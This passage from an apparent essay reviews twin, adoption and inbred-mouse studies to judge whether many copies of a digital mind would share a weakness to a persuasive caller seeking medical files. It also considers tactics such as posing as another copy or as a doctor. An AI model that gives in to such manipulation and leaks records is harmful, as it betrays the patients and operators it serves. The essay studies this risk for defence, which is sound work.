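This dispute is important to geneticists but matters less to someone with a thousand copies, because the correlation of 0.76 describes how alike identical twins are, whatever the cause. A mutation before the twins split is part of their common starting point. The placenta is harder to classify, but its effects are over by birth. Similar treatment during childhood is more of a problem for the comparison, since copies that go straight into different jobs won't have it.

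Priol and colleagues cite concordance rates of 77.6% for identical twins who lived apart and 91.5% for those raised together. Both rates are so far above modern ones that they probably reflect the same selection as Kallmann's, and the difference between them may not mean much. Adoption studies are more informative. Kanwal and colleagues report that in these studies, children born to parents with schizophrenia had more mental illness than other children, whether their adoptive parents were ill or healthy. Children of healthy biological parents had no increased risk when their adoptive parents had schizophrenia.

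### The children of the healthy twin

Studying the twins' children can show more directly whether the healthy twin still carries the vulnerability. Suppose Anna has schizophrenia and her identical twin Birgit doesn't. Birgit's children are genetically as close to Anna as Anna's own children are. If Anna became ill because of a head injury or an infection, and had no unusual genetic risk, neither woman's children should have a high risk. If both women carry a strong genetic risk but only Anna became ill, both sets of children should have a high risk. And if living with an ill parent harms children, Anna's should do worse than Birgit's.

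For comparison, a patient's healthy fraternal twin shares only half of the relevant genes with the patient, so that twin's children share about a quarter. Gottesman and Bertelsen say the design combines elements of twin, family and adoption studies.

The Danish psychiatrist Margit Fischer had first tried this with identical twins, and reported in 1971 that the two groups of children had equal risks. Irving Gottesman and Aksel Bertelsen followed up the same families through the Danish psychiatric register as of 1985, and this time included the fraternal twins, who had seemed too young at the time of Fischer's study. In *Confirming unexpressed genotypes for schizophrenia* (1989), they give the following risks of schizophrenia and related disorders, corrected for age:

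| Parent | Risk to children, identical pairs | Risk to children, fraternal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Twin with schizophrenia | 16.8% | 17.4% |
| Healthy twin | 17.4% | 2.1% |

The children of the healthy identical twins were at as much risk as the children of their ill co-twins. The children of the healthy fraternal twins had about the risk expected for a patient's nephews and nieces (Christensen and Bertelsen, 2018, *Irving I. Gottesman's Collaboration in Psychiatric Genetics Research in Denmark*). Gottesman and Bertelsen concluded that a person can carry the genetic vulnerability for life without becoming ill, unless some environmental stress releases it.

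The percentages are less precise than they look. Priol and colleagues report 24 children of healthy identical twins, so 17.4% is about four people, and the true risk could be anywhere from about 5% to 37%. Four cases would still be surprising if the children had only the general population's risk of schizophrenia. But the count includes related disorders, which are more common, and children from the same family aren't independent cases.

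Kringlen considers the methods unacceptable. He objects that Fischer pooled the children of concordant pairs with those of the ill twins in discordant pairs, that there was little information about the children, and that hardly anyone had examined them in person. He also finds it implausible that the ill twins had almost three times as many children as the healthy ones. Priol and colleagues report only 14 children of ill identical twins, which is hard to reconcile with his statement. The pooling is a serious flaw for comparing the ill twins with the healthy ones. It matters less for comparing the two kinds of healthy twin, 17.4% against 2.1%, because neither group includes children from concordant pairs.

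Kringlen and Cramer studied 22 identical pairs in Norway in which only one twin was ill. The ill twins had 28 adult children, from 12 families, and the healthy twins had 45, from 19 families. Schizophrenia was more common among the ill twins' children, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kringlen thinks the trend may reflect upbringing and family life. Priol and colleagues cite this study alongside the Danish one and report that it found no significant difference.

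The Norwegian sample is too small to support either reading with much confidence. Suppose the healthy twins had lost the vulnerability, and the true risks were 17% for the ill twins' children and 2% for the healthy twins' children. The expected numbers of cases would be about five and one. A result of five and one would be barely significant (p ≈ 0.03), and a result of four and one would not be significant. The study could therefore easily have missed even a large real difference. As for upbringing, Priol and colleagues describe a study by Higgins that found the same risk in children of mothers with schizophrenia whether their own mothers or adoptive mothers raised them, which counts somewhat against Kringlen's explanation.

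On balance, the Danish comparison favours the view that the healthy identical twin usually keeps the inherited part of the vulnerability. Christensen and Bertelsen report a similar pattern among the children of twins when only one twin had unipolar depression (depression without manic episodes), but the two Danish studies are not fully independent because Bertelsen worked on both.

However, the test can't show whether the healthy twin is still in danger. Birgit may have found a calm job, a patient husband and a way of dealing with stress, and these may protect her for good. Her children inherit her genes but not her husband's effect on her. For a digital mind, the nearest equivalent would be taking a copy that had resisted the caller, removing everything it learned after the copying, and trying the caller again. If it then gave in, the original weakness would still be there, but the copy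 might be quite safe with its later learning intact.

Some twins counted as healthy have milder problems. When Kringlen examined the twins of people with typical chronic schizophrenia, about 30% had the same kind of illness, another 30% to 35% had personality disorders or neurotic symptoms, and about 30% were clinically normal. A yes-or-no diagnosis counts the last two groups as "unaffected". Similarly, counting only complete failures among copies of a digital mind may miss those that came close, such as a railway copy that gave the caller three names before it grew suspicious.

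### Differences between conditions

The degree of sharing varies between mental illnesses, and it may vary within a single diagnosis.

| Condition | Concordance, identical | Concordance, fraternal | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 33% | 7% | 79% |
| Delusions and hallucinations, with disorganised symptoms | 55% | – | 90% |
| Delusions and hallucinations, without disorganised symptoms | 10% | – | 12% (may be zero) |
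| Cycloid psychoses | 38.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Bipolar disorder | High or low, depending on the definition | – | 60–80% |

The second and third rows come from one of Cardno and colleagues' London samples. "Disorganised symptoms" here means disordered speech or emotions that don't fit the situation. Part of the gap between 55% and 10% comes from how concordance is defined. In the third row, a pair counts as concordant only if both twins have delusions and hallucinations and neither has disorganised symptoms, so a pair counts as a mismatch if the second twin has all three. The researchers also ran a test that avoids this problem, in which the second twin only needed to have delusions and hallucinations. Concordance was again higher when the first twin had disorganised symptoms, with odds ratios of 3.5 in the schizophrenia samples and 7.7 in the London sample. Neither result remained significant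 after the researchers corrected for testing several combinations, and they call for further confirmation.

If the pattern is real, one person may have become ill mainly because of genes, and another with the same delusions mainly because of events. The concordance rate for the whole diagnosis would then average cases arising from a weakness that twins nearly always share with cases arising from one they seldom share. "Gives in to callers" could be a similar mixture, with some copies giving in because of a deference they all started with and others because of something that happened at work.

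The cycloid psychoses, a group in the German psychiatrist Karl Leonhard's classification, show why the rates in fraternal twins matter. *Different Genetic Background of Schizophrenia Spectrum Psychoses* (1998) found almost equal concordance for them in identical and fraternal twins. The identical-twin rate is close to the rates for schizophrenia, but whatever the twins share here seems to have little to do with genes and could be something in the womb or the home. The study had only 37 identical and 25 fraternal index twins across all its diagnoses, so the near-equality may be partly chance. Kringlen found the same lack of difference for "reactive psychosis", an older diagnosis for breakdowns that follow a distressing event, though he notes that psychiatrists today would diagnose those patients with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

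For bipolar disorder, in which periods of mania and depression alternate, *From Insulin Resistance to Mitochondrial Failure* gives a heritability range similar to that for schizophrenia. Concordance depends heavily on how broadly the illness is defined. Kringlen found it high in identical twins under a broad definition of manic-depressive illness and quite low under a strict one. Often one twin had severe episodes while the other had milder ups and downs that needed no treatment. Christensen and Bertelsen, however, report that so many identical pairs in Denmark were concordant that too few discordant pairs remained for a useful study of their children.

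Common forms of depression and anxiety are probably less heritable. Kringlen cites a large Norwegian study of twins and other siblings by Tambs and Moum, which found a surprisingly small genetic effect on both. So how much identical twins share a mental illness depends on the illness, and how much copies of a digital mind share a vulnerability to manipulation may likewise depend on the kind of manipulation.

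A shared vulnerability can also lead to different illnesses. The same review reports genetic correlations of 0.46 to 0.68 between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, where 1 would mean that both have the same genetic influences. In a pair counted as discordant for schizophrenia, the twin without it may therefore have another illness with some of the same causes. Similarly, the claims copy might hand over files while the railway copy lets the caller reroute a train. Someone who recorded only leaked files would count the two as discordant.

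### What makes one twin ill and not the other

Since the twins' genes are nearly identical, researchers have looked for something that happened to only one twin. Birth complications are an obvious candidate because twins can have very different births, but the evidence is mixed. The American College of Neuropsychopharmacology (ACNP, 2000) lists four studies. In the largest, with 100 discordant pairs, the ill twins had had more complications. Two smaller studies, with 26 and 16 discordant pairs, found no difference, but they relied on people's memories of the births, while the largest also used records. The fourth found a complicated relationship with family history. The 1998 German study found more severe complications in the ill twins, but only for some of its diagnoses, including the cycloid psychoses.

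Some pairs seem to have diverged very early. In *Prenatal origin of schizophrenia in a subgroup of discordant monozygotic twins*, Torrey, Taylor and colleagues examined the developmental histories of 23 identical pairs in which only one twin had schizophrenia, to find when the twins first became markedly different. As the title indicates, they traced the illness in a subgroup back to before birth. These twins already differed before they had any separate experience in the ordinary sense.

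Cannabis use, childhood adversity and migration are possible influences after birth. Cardno and colleagues report that cannabis use and childhood adversity are more closely linked to delusions and hallucinations than to other psychotic symptoms. This fits their finding that delusions and hallucinations may be less heritable when they occur without disorganisation. The link with cannabis is only a correlation, and people who are already becoming ill may be more likely to use it. Comparing identical twins helps because they share the same genetic tendencies, but it doesn't settle whether the drug use or the illness came first.

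No single exposure explains much. *The relative and interactive impact of multiple risk factors* (Glenthøj, Fagerlund and colleagues, 2023), a study of 216 twins, notes that researchers have identified many environmental factors with small individual effects, but that how these combine is poorly understood. Mutations after the egg splits and chance events during brain development could also make twins differ. Twin models can't separate these from life events, because they count everything that makes twins differ, including mistaken diagnoses, as non-shared environment.

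Personality only weakly predicts which twin will become ill. Kringlen reports that it is usually the more introverted, submissive, dependent or obsessive twin, but sometimes the one who had seemed healthier. He adds that nobody has convincingly identified any specific environmental cause. Psychiatrists can tell a patient's healthy twin that the chance of staying well is about two in three, but they can seldom say what has protected that twin so far or whether the protection will last.

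## Whether identical twins are open to the same persuasion

The caller who wants forty medical files relies on persuasion, and several dispositions could make a copy give in to him. The copy may change its mind easily when given new facts, respond strongly to suggestion, trust people too readily, or go along with what others seem to be doing. It may have the ordinary biases that salesmen exploit, or hold its opinions too loosely to defend them. Identical twins could be alike in some of these respects and quite different in others.

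Nobody appears to have sent the same persuasive message, such as a fraudulent email, to both twins in many pairs and published how often both were persuaded. But researchers have given both twins the same test of conformity and measured most of the other dispositions one at a time.

### Going along with the majority

In *Nurtured to follow the crowd*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013) gave 107 identical and 74 fraternal twin pairs in Beijing, aged 7 to 19, a conformity test disguised as a gift. An experimenter showed each child five pens, four with barrels of one colour and one with a barrel of another, and let the child keep one. Choosing a pen in the majority colour counted as conforming. The twins in each pair chose separately and saw different colour combinations, so matching results couldn't come from copying each other or liking the same colour.

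Both twins made the same kind of choice in 57.0% of identical pairs and 58.1% of fraternal pairs. Li and colleagues call these figures concordance rates, but they include pairs in which both twins took the odd pen. About half of the children took each kind of pen, so chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement. The probandwise rate for identical twins, calculated from the study's figures, is about 57%. That is how often one twin took a majority pen when the other did, compared with a base rate of 50.5%.

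With 107 pairs, that small difference could easily be due to chance. The likeness was only just significant (p = 0.04) in a model that used both kinds of twins. In that model, the environment that twins share accounted for 23% of the variation in liability, and genes accounted for none. Either source of likeness would apply to copies, since they share the original's childhood home and genes.

The pen test also involves little pressure, since nobody urges the child to do anything. To check that it measures conformity, Li and colleagues gave it to 162 college students and asked whether they minded bragging about their accomplishments. Those who took the less common pen minded somewhat less. This is weak evidence that pen choice measures how people respond to pressure.

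An older experiment came closer to real pressure. In *An Experimental Study of Mutual Behaviour Imitation and Person Perception*, Wilde (1970) had twins judge which of two lights had stayed on longer. In one condition they first saw what they believed were their co-twin's answers. Wilde had programmed these answers and made 20 of the 60 wrong. He then counted the extra mistakes each twin made on those 20 trials. Identical twins followed their supposed co-twin more than fraternal twins did, but the difference was significant only among the first-born, and Wilde calls the evidence marginal.

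If he was right, the caller might do better to pose as another copy than as a supervisor. The result also complicates other twin comparisons, because identical twins who follow each other's lead will be alike partly through contact, which copies in separate workplaces may not have.

### Changing one's mind

The best evidence on belief change comes from *Quantifying the heritability of belief formation* (Vellani, Garrett and colleagues, 2022). The study tested 184 identical and 80 fraternal twin pairs, mostly women. The identical twins were 50 years old on average, so most had had plenty of time to live separate lives.

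Participants read short descriptions of 40 unpleasant events, such as burglary or card fraud, and estimated how likely each was to happen to them. After each estimate, they saw for two seconds how often the event happens to people like them. They then estimated all 40 risks again. Someone who first put the risk of card fraud at 20%, saw a figure of 30% and then answered 27% had moved 7 percentage points towards the information. A move in the other direction counted as negative. On average, people moved 7.2 points towards the information.

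Vellani and colleagues also computed a learning score, which is high if a person revises their estimates more when the first estimate was further off. Participants rated how vividly they could imagine the events and how bad the events would be, and tried to recall the figures they had seen.

| Measure | Correlation, identical twins | Correlation, fraternal twins | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
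| Movement towards new information | 0.32 | 0.10 | 13% |
| Learning score | 0.27 | 0.18 | 15% |
| First estimate of the risk | 0.34 | 0.15 | 27% |
| Vividness of imagination | 0.47 | 0.29 | 28% |
| How negative the events seemed | 0.39 | 0.12 | 35% |
| Memory for the figures | 0.40 | 0.25 | 39% |

Identical twins were most alike in how vividly they imagined the events. This might matter for fraud, because people also gave higher risk estimates for events they could picture clearly. A caller who describes a patient who will die unless the files arrive within the hour is relying on the listener's imagination. But the study doesn't show that vivid descriptions change beliefs, since people may find it easier to imagine what they already expect.

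The figures for movement towards new information are less certain than they appear in the table. Vellani and colleagues give a range of 0.30 to 0.34 for the identical twins' correlation, which they calculated by randomly relabelling the twins in each pair as A and B 10,000 times. That range leaves out the uncertainty from testing only these 184 pairs. With sampling error included, the range is roughly 0.18 to 0.44 for identical twins and roughly −0.12 to 0.31 for fraternal twins, so the two overlap.

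The heritability estimate, whose 95% interval runs from practically zero to 28%, is also hard to reconcile with the correlation between identical twins. The best-fitting model contains only genes and non-shared environment, which means that the correlation should equal the heritability, about 0.13. The reported correlation is 0.32. Doubling the gap between the identical and fraternal correlations, the rough method that gave a sensible answer for schizophrenia, gives a heritability of 44%. The mismatch may arise because the correlations control for differences between the two twins on the other measures, which can make twins look more alike than they are. Vellani and colleagues report that leaving out the controls did not change their results, so this may not be the whole explanation. They acknowledge that the study had little statistical power for this measure.

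### How noise hides a resemblance

Measurement noise pulls such correlations down. A participant may misread a figure, type the wrong number or lose interest by the thirtieth event. None of this is a lasting feature of the person, but it makes the twins' scores differ, and a twin model counts it as non-shared environment. If a share R of the variation in scores reflects something stable (the test's reliability), then

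observed correlation = true correlation × R

With a reliability of 0.6, for example, an observed correlation of 0.32 would mean a true correlation of 0.53.

*An Analysis of Heritability in Preferences Using Behavioral Models of Decision Making* describes a related problem in measuring twins' preferences about risk and uncertainty. The usual method, which takes a simple score from people's choices as a proxy for their preferences, overstated the influence of each twin's own environment. When the researchers instead estimated preferences with a model of how people decide, genes had more influence than earlier work had suggested.

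Testing people only once can make an ability look less or more heritable than it would after practice. Wilde reanalysed two experiments from the 1930s in which twins had practised a task repeatedly. In one, motor skill showed no significant heritability on the first trial but clear heritability by the sixth. In the other, mechanical ability showed heritability at first, but this vanished with practice because the fraternal twins became as alike as the identical ones.

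Whether the company should correct for noise depends on what it wants to predict. If the caller telephones each copy once, the outcome depends partly on passing circumstances, such as whether the copy is busy, so a correlation that includes some noise may predict it better. An attacker who can keep trying will eventually catch each copy at a bad moment, so his success depends more on the copies' stable dispositions, which are more alike than one test suggests.

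### One message, two twins

Suppose 10% of people fall for a certain message, and identical twins' liabilities to fall for it correlate at 0.32. Under the threshold model, a person falls for the message if their liability is more than 1.28 standard deviations above average. The probability that both twins are above that point is about 0.0226. Dividing by 0.10 gives a concordance of about 23%.

So if one twin falls for the message, the other is a little over twice as likely as a stranger to fall for it too, but still has about a three in four chance of resisting it. If the correlation were 0.76, as it is for schizophrenia, the other twin's risk would be about 52%. If it were 0.13, as Vellani and colleagues' model implies, the risk would be about 14%, hardly more than a stranger's.

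A concordance of 23% at this base rate of 10% gives a correlation of 0.14 between twins' outcomes. A thousand copies as alike as these twins would count as about seven independent minds. The company should expect 100 of the copies to fall for the message, with a standard deviation of about 112, compared with about 9 for a thousand unrelated people.

The example treats a tendency to adjust risk estimates as a tendency to fall for fraud, but the two may be only weakly related. Adjusting towards accurate statistics is usually sensible. A person who does it readily might be easy to deceive with false figures, but might also be quick to believe a warning about the caller.

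Twins are probably also less alike than copies would be after a year. The twins in this study had been gathering separate experiences for about fifty years, while the claims copy and the railway copy share everything from before the morning of the copying. For copies that change no faster than people do, 23% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

### Suggestion and trust

Hypnotists measure suggestibility fairly directly, by making suggestions, such as that a person's arm is becoming too heavy to lift, and recording how many take effect. Psychologists have used twins to study whether suggestibility is inherited, as in *The heritability of hypnotic susceptibility in twins* (1973). But even a strong resemblance between twins would be a poor guide to the caller's chances, because someone who agrees to be hypnotised is cooperating with the hypnotist, and the claims copy has not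 agreed to cooperate with the caller.

Trust matters more directly, since the caller needs the copy to believe he is who he claims to be. Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma (2014), in *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust*, surveyed 1,012 Dutch twins and their relatives. Participants rated three statements about trusting others, such as "I completely trust most other people", and three about how much others trusted them. Estimated heritability was 5% for trusting others and 13% for feeling trusted, and neither was significantly different from zero.

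From the twins alone, Van Lange and colleagues would have estimated heritabilities of 16% and 17%, close to the correlations between identical twins. But in the larger sample, which included a wide range of relatives, resemblance did not fall as relatives became more distant. Spouses, who are not genetically related, correlated at 0.10 and 0.19, about as much as identical twins did.

Noise explains only part of this. When 59 other people filled in the scales twice, two months apart, their scores correlated at 0.76 for trust in others and 0.53 for others' trust in them. Correcting for this noise raises the identical twins' correlations to about 0.21 and 0.32. The sample had only 186 identical twins, or at most 93 pairs, so the true values could be well above or below these. Van Lange and colleagues also mention an experiment in which people played a trust game for money. The estimated heritability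 was 10% to 20%, though willingness to take risks may have affected how people played.

Van Lange and colleagues suggest that trust depends mostly on how other people have behaved towards us, and that losing a job or being burgled could change it for some time. They contrast people who detect fraud for a living with people whose work shows them others' kindness. If they are right, trust is one of the dispositions most likely to diverge between copies. The claims copy, which deals with padded invoices and invented burglaries, might become less trusting than the copy that answers patients' questions.

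Even if genes have almost no effect on trust, it doesn't follow that the copies would differ much after a year. If the original was burgled at thirty, all thousand copies remember it, whereas an identical twin may never have been burgled. Trust can therefore be nearly the same in every copy just after copying, even if genes explain almost none of it. The retest correlation of 0.76 also suggests that a person's level of trust is mostly stable for at least two months.

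### Weaknesses that nearly everyone has

Salesmen and fraudsters often rely on biases in how people choose. One is the compromise effect, a preference for the middle option. A shop that adds a very expensive camera to its window may sell more of its previously most expensive camera, because that one now looks moderate. Simonson and Sela (2011), in *On the Heritability of Consumer Decision Making*, compared identical and fraternal twins and found a large heritable effect on the preference for compromise options, but found none on the preference for dominating options, which are clearly better than another option on offer.

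Their earlier paper, *On the Heritability of Choice, Judgment, and "Irrationality"* (2009), reports no sign of heritable differences in several common errors of judgement. One was anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates towards it. Another was availability, in which people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. (Twin researchers have found moderate heritability for some other biases, including the habit of sticking with whatever option is the default, so the result may not hold for biases in general.)

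Copies could still share anchoring even if its heritability is low. Heritability measures how much of the variation between people is associated with genetic differences, and if nearly everyone has a bias, there is little variation to explain. For example, the number of fingers has low heritability because genes give almost everyone ten, and much of the variation among adults comes from accidents.

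Suppose an anchoring trick works on 95% of people, and the other 5% escape only because they happen to be distracted. Identical twins would then be no more alike in their responses than strangers. Their concordance would be 95%, the same as the base rate, and both the heritability and the correlation between outcomes would be zero. A company that looked only at the heritability and the correlation might feel safe, even though the caller could use the trick on all thousand copies and expect it to work on 950 of them.

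The company therefore needs to know how common a weakness is as well as how closely twins resemble each other in it. In the study by Vellani and colleagues, people moved towards new information by an average of 7.2 points, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 88% of people moved towards the new information overall. The twin correlations measure how closely twins resembled each other in how far they moved compared with other people, so they don't show how common it was to move at all.

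Conformity seems to be widespread too. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, people judged which of several lines matched another in length after actors posing as participants gave an obviously wrong answer. *Asch Study Reimagined*, from Neuroscience News, reports that in a recent replication with 210 people, 33% of answers were wrong. Paying people for correct answers reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. People who were more open to new experience conformed less, while intelligence and self-esteem made no clear difference. Most answers were correct, but a third is a high error rate for an easy question, and an attacker would not need to find an unusually weak copy.

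An attacker who refines his message also makes it more universal. Suppose a message that fooled 10% of people comes to fool half of them, and liabilities still correlate at 0.32. If one twin is fooled, the other's risk is then 60%, but most of that is the new base rate, and copies of other people would be nearly as exposed.

Whether a copy checks before it acts may matter more than any of these biases. *Are identical twins more similar in their decision making styles* recorded how twins looked up information on a computer display before making a choice. Identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins in how much they looked up, but not in how selectively or in what pattern they searched. If the original of the thousand copies seldom looked things up, many of the copies may hand over the files without checking the caller's number.

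### Opinions that are hard to shift

Persuasion also depends on the attitude it targets. Olson, Vernon and colleagues (2001), in *The heritability of attitudes*, asked 195 identical and 141 fraternal pairs about 30 topics and found that some attitudes were much more heritable than others. Views on the death penalty, voluntary euthanasia and organised religion were among the more heritable. The psychologist Abraham Tesser suggested that genes influence such attitudes indirectly, through inherited traits such as temperament.

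Tesser reported in 1993 that people defend their more heritable attitudes more firmly. *Social influence constrained by the heritability of attitudes* (Schwab, 2014) describes an experiment in which participants saw false reports of how other people had answered. They shifted less towards the supposed majority on the more heritable attitudes. In *Attitude Heritability, Attitude-Change and Physiological Responsivity* (Tesser et al., 1998), 34 people were asked to write essays against their own views, which tends to pull people's opinions towards what they have written. The more heritable attitudes again changed less.

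Schwab tested the idea with 96 psychology students in 32 groups of three. Each group spent six minutes discussing a topic on which attitudes are highly heritable, such as abortion or the death penalty, and six minutes on one where they are less heritable, such as easy access to birth control. The students rated their attitudes before and after on a scale from −3 to 3. Their ratings changed by an average of 0.71 points on the more heritable topics and 0.91 on the less heritable ones. Schwab calls this difference marginal (p = 0.08), but used a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.15.

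The results for whole groups were clearer. The spread of opinion within a group shrank by about 30% on the less heritable topics but did not shrink on the more heritable ones. This difference was statistically significant, but the comparison used only 24 of the 32 groups. Schwab had to leave out five because their members agreed before the discussion, and he excluded three more as outliers.

It is also unclear whether heritability itself made the difference. Many students will have argued about abortion and the death penalty before, but few will have a practised opinion on castration as a punishment for sex crimes, one of the less heritable topics. Practice in defending a view might explain the resistance just as well. The students were also not twins, and Schwab took the heritability figures from Olson and colleagues' Canadian sample, so his experiment can't show whether a pair of twins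 would resist the same argument.

If the pattern is real, though, conversation would have the least effect on the attitudes in which people with the same genes are most alike, so a year among different colleagues would mostly change the other opinions of the company's copies. That would protect the copies if the original was convinced that medical records are private, because every copy would refuse the caller. But if the original was convinced that one should always obey a doctor, the copies would probably still believe it after a year in their separate jobs, and the caller could get the records from any of them by saying he is a doctor.

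## What a separate life changes in genetically identical people and animals

Most of the twins in the studies of illness and persuasion grew up in the same home. Twins who grew up apart should be a better comparison for the company's copies, which will spend their year in different cities among different people. Studies of genetically identical mice show how individuals diverge from week to week, and studies of twins' immune systems show what happens to a defence that learns from attacks.

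### Twins who grew up apart

Between 1979 and 2000, the psychologist Thomas Bouchard and his colleagues at the University of Minnesota gave separated twins a week of psychological and medical tests. Their best-known paper, *Sources of human psychological differences* (1990), reports that identical twins raised apart were about as alike in personality, interests and social attitudes as identical twins raised together. The sample then included 56 identical pairs raised apart, with an average age of 41. *A Reevaluation of the 1990 “Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart”* (Joseph, 2022) reports that, on average, these twins spent five months together as babies and then 30 years apart before they met again.

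Tellegen, Bouchard and colleagues (1988), in *Personality Similarity in Twins Reared Apart and Together*, give the personality results in detail. They gave one questionnaire to 44 identical pairs raised apart, 217 identical pairs raised together and 27 fraternal pairs raised apart, and found these correlations:

| Scale | Identical, apart | Identical, together | Fraternal, apart |
|---|---|---|---|
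| Median of the 11 main scales | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Constraint | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Social closeness | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.30 |

Constraint is probably the most relevant scale for the caller, because people who score high on it describe themselves as cautious, conventional and deferential. Identical twins who grew up together seem to be no more alike in constraint than those raised apart. Social closeness is an exception, since Tellegen and colleagues found that the family home had a significant effect on it.

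Even so, a correlation of 0.49 means that the scores of identical twins raised apart differ on average by about 71% as much as the scores of two strangers. The figure for twins raised together is 69%, so growing up apart can't be the main reason that twins differ. Part of the difference is noise, because when people filled in the questionnaire twice, 30 days apart, their two sets of scores correlated at only 0.82 to 0.92. Tellegen and colleagues guess that lasting effects of the environment account for no more than 20% to 35% of the variation, compared with about 50% for genes.

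If copies are like these twins, the company can't expect them to become much more varied simply by working in different offices, because whatever makes twins differ also affects children raised in the same home.

Joseph, a long-standing critic of such studies, objects that most of the Minnesota twins volunteered after seeing media coverage, and that pairs who are strikingly alike may be keener to volunteer. He also points out that the twins had spent an average of 112.5 weeks in contact with each other, and one pair had spent 1,233 weeks, or nearly 24 years. In three older studies of 75 identical pairs in all, he counts 56 pairs who had contact while growing up and 42 in which a relative raised at least one twin. He adds that even twins who never meet are the same age, grow up in the same period and look alike, so people may treat them similarly.

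The data on fraternal twins partly address the first objection. If similar pairs were more likely to volunteer, fraternal twins raised apart should also look unusually alike, but their correlation for constraint was only 0.04. That figure comes from 27 pairs, and stories about very similar twins may attract identical twins in particular. Still, selective volunteering would have to be very strong to produce the whole gap between 0.04 and the identical twins' 0.57.

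Joseph's case is stronger for intelligence. The 1990 paper reported Wechsler IQ correlations of 0.69 for identical twins raised apart and 0.88 for those raised together. It estimated that about 70% of the variation in IQ is associated with genetic differences, but it left out the fraternal twins, whom the researchers had planned to use as a control group. Later correlations from nearly the whole sample were 0.62 for 74 identical pairs and 0.50 for 52 fraternal pairs, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.17). Joseph concludes that the study found no reliable evidence that IQ is heritable. This goes too far, because a small sample can miss a real difference. If the true correlation for fraternal twins were half that for identical twins, as a simple genetic model predicts, a study of this size would still miss the difference about 30% of the time.

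As with schizophrenia, the company has little reason to care whether genes or upbringing made the twins alike. Contact between the twins is a more serious problem. If they stayed alike because they kept meeting, their likeness is weak evidence about copies that never speak to each other.

Some experiences do seem to make identical twins differ. Horvath and Fabricant, in *IQ differences of identical twins reared apart*, sorted pairs into three groups by how much their schooling had differed. The average IQ gap was 5.8 points in the group with the most similar schooling, 12.1 in the middle group and 15.1 in the group with the least similar, and the correlations were 0.87, 0.80 and 0.56. A gap of about 15 points is close to what one would expect between strangers. But *Identical Twins Can Have Significant IQ Differences, Shock Study Reveals*, from ScienceAlert, notes that only 10 of the 87 pairs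 were in the least similar group, so the true correlation for that group could be anywhere from around zero to almost 0.9.

Separated twins can also become more alike. PsyPost's *Groundbreaking study reveals the impact of genetics on IQ scores over time* describes a study that followed young identical twins raised apart and found that their IQ scores converged as they grew older. Bouchard and colleagues had suggested that genes work largely by influencing the environment a child ends up in, which could explain this. For example, a child who likes books will look for them in any town. The copies have less freedom to shape their environment because the company assigns their jobs, but each can still choose its friends and what it reads in the evening.

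### Forty mice in one enclosure

Twin studies usually test people once or twice, long after their lives have separated. With mice, researchers can watch the whole process.

In 2013, a German team published an experiment with 40 female mice from one inbred strain. At four weeks old, the mice moved into a large enclosure with several levels, connecting tubes and nesting boxes. They lived there together for three months, while 20 antennas picked up signals from a chip under each mouse's skin.

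The team measured each mouse's "roaming entropy", or how evenly it spread its time over the enclosure. If p₁ to p₂₀ are the shares of its time that a mouse spends near each antenna, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₀ log p₂₀)

With base-2 logarithms, a mouse that never leaves one nesting box scores 0, one that divides its time equally among four spots scores 2, and one that divides its time equally among all twenty scores about 4.3. A mouse that runs a lot can still score low if it stays in one corner.

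The mice differed a little in the first period of 24 days and much more later. The team added up each mouse's roaming scores from period to period, and by the end of the fourth period the variance of these totals was 22 times as large as at the start. Much of this increase comes from adding up the scores. If every mouse had kept its first score in each period, the totals would have been four times as far apart by the end, and their variance 16 times as large. Because the actual figure was above 16, the mice must have differed more in later periods than in the first. Early differences also didn't significantly predict how quickly a mouse's total would grow.

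*Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* avoids the problem by using averages for each period, and individual differences again grew over 12 weeks. Of its 38 mice, 15 kept roaming widely, 15 roamed less as they got used to the enclosure, 6 roamed more, and 2 fell in between. *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality* reports a similar divergence among genetically identical mice in another large enclosure, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on one laboratory's enclosure.

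The German team also counted new nerve cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. Mice that had roamed more widely over the three months tended to have grown more of them (r = 0.46), and roaming accounted for about a fifth of the variation. The total amount of movement was not clearly related to the number of new cells (r = 0.13). According to *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?*, it is still unclear how much of the mice's individuality the new cells cause.

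The mice had almost the same genes and the same surroundings. The team suggests that they still came to behave differently because they were never quite identical. Inbred mice still carry a few mutations of their own, they develop in different positions in the womb, and chance affects which genes are active. One mouse may therefore be slightly bolder on its first night and find the top level. It then has experiences that the others lack, and these influence where it goes next.

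Copies of a digital mind could diverge in the same way even if the company gave them all the same job. They would start out more alike than the mice, but each copy's first caller would say something different, and the copy's answers would affect what it heard next.

We can't tell from the experiment whether the mice also stopped sharing weaknesses. Forty mice with different roaming habits might all eat the same poisoned bait. In *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018) compared 40 mice in an enriched enclosure with 40 in standard cages and found that enrichment made only some traits more variable.

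### What a virus does to one twin's defences

The immune system is a better model for defences that learn. After an infection, some of the cells that recognised the pathogen survive and respond faster if it returns. Identical twins who catch different infections should therefore end up with different defences.

Brodin and colleagues (2015) compared many features of the immune system in twins and found that heredity explained surprisingly little of the variation. They also found an unusually large effect from cytomegalovirus, a common herpesvirus that stays in the body for life, usually without symptoms in healthy people. *Impact of Cytomegalovirus Infection and Genetic Background* explains that the virus markedly changes the proportions of different T cells, a type of white blood cell, and that the body has to keep using resources to control it. In a later study by the same group, *Aging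 and CMV discordance are associated with increased immune diversity*, identical twins' immune systems differed more if the twins were older or if only one of them carried the virus.

A single viral infection that most people never notice can make the immune systems of two genetically identical people measurably different. Because the virus is important, this is the strongest evidence that separate experience can change an immune defence.

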